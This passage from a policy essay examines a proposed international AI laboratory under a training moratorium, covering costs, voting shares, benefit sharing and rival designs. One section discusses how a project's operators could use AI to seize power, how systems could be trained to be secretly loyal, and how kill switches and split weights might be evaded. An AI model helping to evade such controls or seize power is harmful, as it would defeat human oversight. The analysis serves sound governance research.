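| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
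| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

CFG's proposed laboratory is designed to compete with the leading companies by 2026, and CFG expects it to earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could start much smaller. Juijn and colleagues say OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of the newest chips of 2024. At the prices estimated for CFG's laboratory, even 5,000 superchips, with their share of the buildings and connections, would cost only about €600 million.

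Matching the models of 2026 would take much more computation. Each GB200 superchip contains two chips, and each chip does a little over twice as many operations a second as an H100. At 40% of that speed, all 200,000 superchips together could complete a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the earlier estimate for early 2026, in about three weeks. Juijn and colleagues would divide the superchips among at most five campuses, and one campus with 40,000 superchips would need a little over three months. The European design would therefore be large enough for MAGIC to reproduce a frontier model of that size and test several alternatives.

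A laboratory with competitors would have to keep growing. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of about 2.4 each year, and Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, warn that catching up gets more expensive the longer Europe waits. MAGIC would avoid most of this as long as the moratorium held. Its members would still have to replace the chips, which CFG says last four years on average. They would also have to pay for much tighter security, because most of MAGIC's work would need the upper security tier that CFG reserves for sensitive programmes.

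The governments concerned could afford these sums, though they far exceed the €800 million in private pledges for the European laboratory launched in December 2026. Hiring may be harder. CFG cites the European Union's supercomputing body, which missed its recruitment target in 2023 and ended up with 36 staff. Staff at MAGIC would also have to accept surveillance and the threat of prison. But unlike any other public laboratory, MAGIC would be the only legal employer for people who wanted to work on the most advanced models.

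### The case for having no laboratory

If nobody can yet prove an advanced system safe, governments could keep the ban and leave out the laboratory. Wood sets out the arguments on both sides. The case for a single developer is that no ban will last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let some rogue group build superintelligence, so it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first.

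Wood nevertheless prefers to start with a ban on everyone, because even a careful team might lose control of what it built, and narrow AI systems could help inspectors maintain a ban for longer than people expect. He would allow a single developer later, if scientists learned to predict a new system's abilities before switching it on. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* combines a joint laboratory with a ban. The laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, but nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

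Miotti's later work puts more weight on the ban. He was the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then make the ban stable, and scientists would build the foundations for powerful AI under human control only after that. The plan's published summary doesn't mention a joint laboratory, but the full plan seems to have kept some form of joint development, since readers' comments beneath the summary discuss a body called GUARD and one compares the core idea to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

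In June 2026 Miotti wrote that an international prohibition on superintelligence was "the only solution", because no technical way of keeping control was in sight. He wanted governments to act within the few years in which they could still detect an attempt to build it. His essay doesn't mention an international laboratory, but it is a short appeal for a ban, so the omission doesn't mean he rejects MAGIC. If he is right about the science, though, MAGIC's stopping rule would prevent it from building anything more capable until the science changed, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

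In the meantime, MAGIC would be a research institute with a well-guarded collection of existing models. That could still be valuable, especially if the ban failed and someone needed to know how to build a safer system. Governments could withhold permission to train larger models until independent judges had accepted a proof of safety for a model no more capable than existing ones.

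## Who would control the laboratory and share its benefits

Somebody at MAGIC would have to decide when to train a larger model and who could use it. Hausenloy and colleagues explain who could join the laboratory but hardly discuss who would make these decisions.

### What members would get

The United States and China might start the project with a small coalition, as long as they promised early on to let every other country join. Membership would be open to many countries, but access to the most advanced research would be restricted. The laboratory would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest, and try to recruit from many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues expect governments to join even without access to this research, because they would gain economically and the world would be safer.

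The proposal doesn't specify voting rules, who could order the laboratory to release or shut down a model, or how a country could leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A country leaving MAGIC would take home whatever its scientists had learned, and the other members could do little except cut off its supply of chips.

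Hausenloy and colleagues also leave the mechanism for sharing benefits for later. They cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent and credit it with giving developing countries access to lifesaving medicines. TRIPS is an odd choice because it obliges most member countries to grant patents on medicines, and developing countries had to campaign for the 2001 declaration confirming that they could override those patents to protect public health.

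Claire Dennis has since worked on the missing mechanism. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) say countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. MAGIC could hardly share the resources, since its members would have agreed not to build advanced systems. It could share access, but many poor countries are short of the computers and reliable internet connections people need to use AI. Money is the safest thing to share, but it gives the recipients no say over the technology. Some governments want that say more than the money, because they don't want to depend on foreign systems they can't influence. MAGIC could help poor countries grow, but nearly every country would have to accept that dependence.

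Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading countries could tie benefits to compliance with safety rules, but warn that these countries could use the same power to push weaker ones into unrelated concessions. A monopoly would make both easier. A government that loses access to one company's models today can turn to another company, but a government cut off by MAGIC would have no other supplier. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that the rivalry between the United States and China already significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. Members would want a rule against cutting anyone off over a trade dispute.

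### What most countries would give up

Brazil, for example, would have to forbid its companies and universities from training large models, and tighten the ban as the cap fell. In return, the laboratory would promise Brazil a share of the benefits, but it would vet its research before sharing it, even with members. Brazil couldn't tell whether its share was fair or whether the laboratory was as careful as it said. Most other governments would be in the same position.

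Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the current situation is already worse, because a small group of companies develops the technology in secret and developing countries, which may suffer some of the worst damage, can do little to restrain them. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 supports this reply, since no other government had a vote on it.

But the reply compares only how much say countries have and leaves out their other options. Brazil has almost no say in what OpenAI does today, but it can buy from a competitor, download a Chinese model or fund its own. MAGIC would take away some of these options, so it would have to give countries real influence in return. A seat in an assembly would not be enough if the assembly never learned what the laboratory was building.

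Narrower powers would also help. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that some AI issues don't need it. Brazil might accept international control of large training runs more readily if it still controlled how Brazilians used the results.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most complete rival design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The design includes a draft treaty, shares and voting rules, but MacAskill presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

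He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, tells the history. The United States could have built the network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members put in money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Private firms competed for contracts to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

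Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic a country had, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so that Europe couldn't block them forever. In practice most votes were unanimous.

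MacAskill's project would have nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The founders would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. They would divide the shares as follows:

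| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. Half of the 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. A country of 55 million people would get roughly 0.06% of the project. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI and its products.

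MacAskill would limit training outside the project to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's cap. He also wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause at the most dangerous moments. MAGIC would pause first, so the two plans would require quite different things from countries outside the founding group.

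### Counting the votes

If each share carries one vote, the United States can win every ordinary decision alone with its 52%. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To pass one, the United States needs another 14.7% of the votes and the support of five other founders. It can block any major decision because the other shares total only 48%. Any four of the other founders can also block one, though four would hold only about 7.5% of the shares on average. Together, the nine founders hold 67%, just enough to decide anything even if every other country objects.

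Companies and individuals could invest but not vote. If they bought 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds of the votes. It would have slightly more than two-thirds at the start, before anyone had bought any of those shares. In either case, only the rule requiring six founders would stop it from taking major decisions alone, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that rule out. The omission is probably an oversight, but it removes most of the other founders' protection.

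Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions either. The project would have to follow a scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently order a larger run by itself. That decision should need the widest agreement in a laboratory like MAGIC, which exists because training itself may be dangerous.

The American majority is meant to make the plan feasible, since the United States leads in AI and would probably refuse an equal vote with New Zealand. It would still gain from partners who share the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee it the first chips off the production line. Those partners could also threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines if it went ahead alone. The partners would join because they might otherwise have no influence over AGI. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is "unrepresentative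 and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

China's membership is the biggest problem. MacAskill would not make China a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and would let China buy shares. Even if China bought every share for sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, including its portion of the 10%, and it needs more than a third to block a major decision. It would have to stop its own frontier training in exchange for a permanent minority of the votes. China is more likely to be interested in Scher and colleagues' proposal, which gives it a veto, or Goldstein and Salib's, which gives it half of the computing power.

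*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China has proposed, distinguishes international institutions open to every state from clubs of like-minded states, which accept fewer members for the sake of cohesion. MacAskill's project begins as a club, like the American-led partnership that Belfield proposes. A club may work for a project designed to develop AI faster than everyone else, but MAGIC is designed to go slowly, so a major power outside it could overtake it. MAGIC would therefore have to give China much more than MacAskill's project does, which would make U.S. government support harder to win.

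### Could anyone overrule the laboratory?

Votes matter only while the people running the laboratory obey them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how they might stop obeying. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides whose instructions its systems follow. If those systems then speed up AI research, the project could reach superintelligence well before anyone else. It might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop them from catching up. It would then in effect be a world government, and would give power back only if it chose to.

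How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and whether one project keeps the improvement to itself, both of which are unknown. According to the note, an international project could also be harder for outsiders to restrain. A government can seize a company that becomes too powerful, and other countries can threaten a government, for instance by withholding chip-making equipment. If a consortium included the whole chip supply chain, fewer outsiders could threaten it, so the restraint would have to come mostly from its members.

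The note still prefers a coalition of democracies to one government or a company, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It also prefers this coalition to one of all countries. Its reasons include a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31% in the countries most likely to join. The note also argues that representing 100 million people instead of one ruler is a far bigger gain than going from 100 million to 8 billion. That may be true of the range of moral views represented, but MAGIC's moratorium depends on the other billions complying, and this argument doesn't give them a reason to.

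MAGIC would have little power over anyone while it studied models no better than existing ones. The danger that its operators would use AI to seize power would begin once the laboratory had a proof of safety and permission to build more capable models. A safe system would increase this danger in one respect, because a system that reliably obeys its operators is also more useful to operators who want to seize power. Members would need safeguards in place before the laboratory reached that stage.

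MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project's data centres once AGI exists. The data centres would be spread across the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. If technically feasible, engineers would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use them.

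The switches and the split weights would help, but both have gaps. Soldiers who controlled a building might disconnect its switch, unless the computers needed regular permission from abroad to keep running. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but chips need usable weights to run a model, and half of the chips would be in the United States. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

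Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a model for day-to-day safety decisions. The comparison is useful for setting rules about who approves an experiment and what happens when containment fails. It is less useful for stopping a host government from keeping the results, because advanced AI could give a government much more control over the world economy than a dangerous virus would. MAGIC could at least let two or three members halt a training run and require a large majority to resume it.

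Intelsat's temporary terms are the weakest part of the comparison. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, and from 1973 its vote could not exceed 40%. But in 1964 everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the United States cared most about the early decisions. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. By then the American lead might have grown enormously, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if it expected that. Members unhappy with Intelsat could also turn to rival satellites, and later to cables, but they would have no such alternative under a monopoly on AI.

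### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having one Western AGI project with having several. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

With one project, no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Somebody could more easily train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, since fewer independent experts could discover this. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. A president can also supervise one project much more closely than five, which would remove a centre of power separate from the government.

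They doubt that the benefits make up for this. Regulation could limit the race between Western companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies examine each other's models. A single project would be harder to steal from, but China would put more effort into doing so. China might also speed up its own work in response, which could make the wider race worse.

How far this applies to MAGIC depends on whether China joins. If it did, a merger would have no rival national project to provoke, and much of Hadshar and Davidson's case against the benefits would no longer apply. Their argument about power would get stronger, because they assume China would still have its own project, whereas MAGIC would leave no lawful competitor anywhere. Their judgement also reflects their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is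 lower than many people in the field put it. Somebody who thinks that danger is much larger, as supporters of MAGIC generally do, could accept Hadshar and Davidson's whole argument about power and still prefer one project.

The main reply is that shared control restrains each country better than a national project would. An American president could give orders to an American laboratory, but under MacAskill's main proposal the president would need five other governments to agree before deploying a model. This is a good argument for preferring an international project to a national one. It is less persuasive when the alternative is several well-regulated companies, and MacAskill names concentration of power as one of his main hesitations about an international project in that comparison. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing the note, partly because he now thinks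 ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

### A monopoly on training only

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which the single project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The project would have to give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. Customers would get lower prices and a choice of supplier. Many more experts would also work with the models and might notice problems.

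Letting companies adapt the laboratory's models would fit MAGIC fairly well, because the main danger it is meant to prevent comes from large training runs. It would also weaken the legitimacy objection, since a Brazilian company could adapt a model for Brazilian hospitals without asking the laboratory what to build. But MAGIC could share only models it had proved safe, and the proof would have to cover any changes companies made later, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. It would be safer for the laboratory to keep the weights and let companies adapt models on its computers, but it could then cut off any company's access.

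Hadshar and Davidson suggest a stricter rule for any leading project, which would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) At the growth rates mentioned earlier, a tenfold gap is a little under a year of progress, so nobody could get very far ahead. MAGIC could not adopt this rule without giving up its monopoly, because the buyers would be the rival developers that the moratorium forbids.

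Hadshar and Davidson see a deeper problem with all such arrangements. Competing companies have to sell their best products to survive, but a monopoly shares them only because a rule requires it, and those in charge can change the rule. They had not seen a plan for a single project that came close to solving this. MacAskill's later design goes further than most by giving other countries control of some of the switches and weights. The members of MAGIC would need to insist on something similar while the laboratory still depended on them for chips and money.
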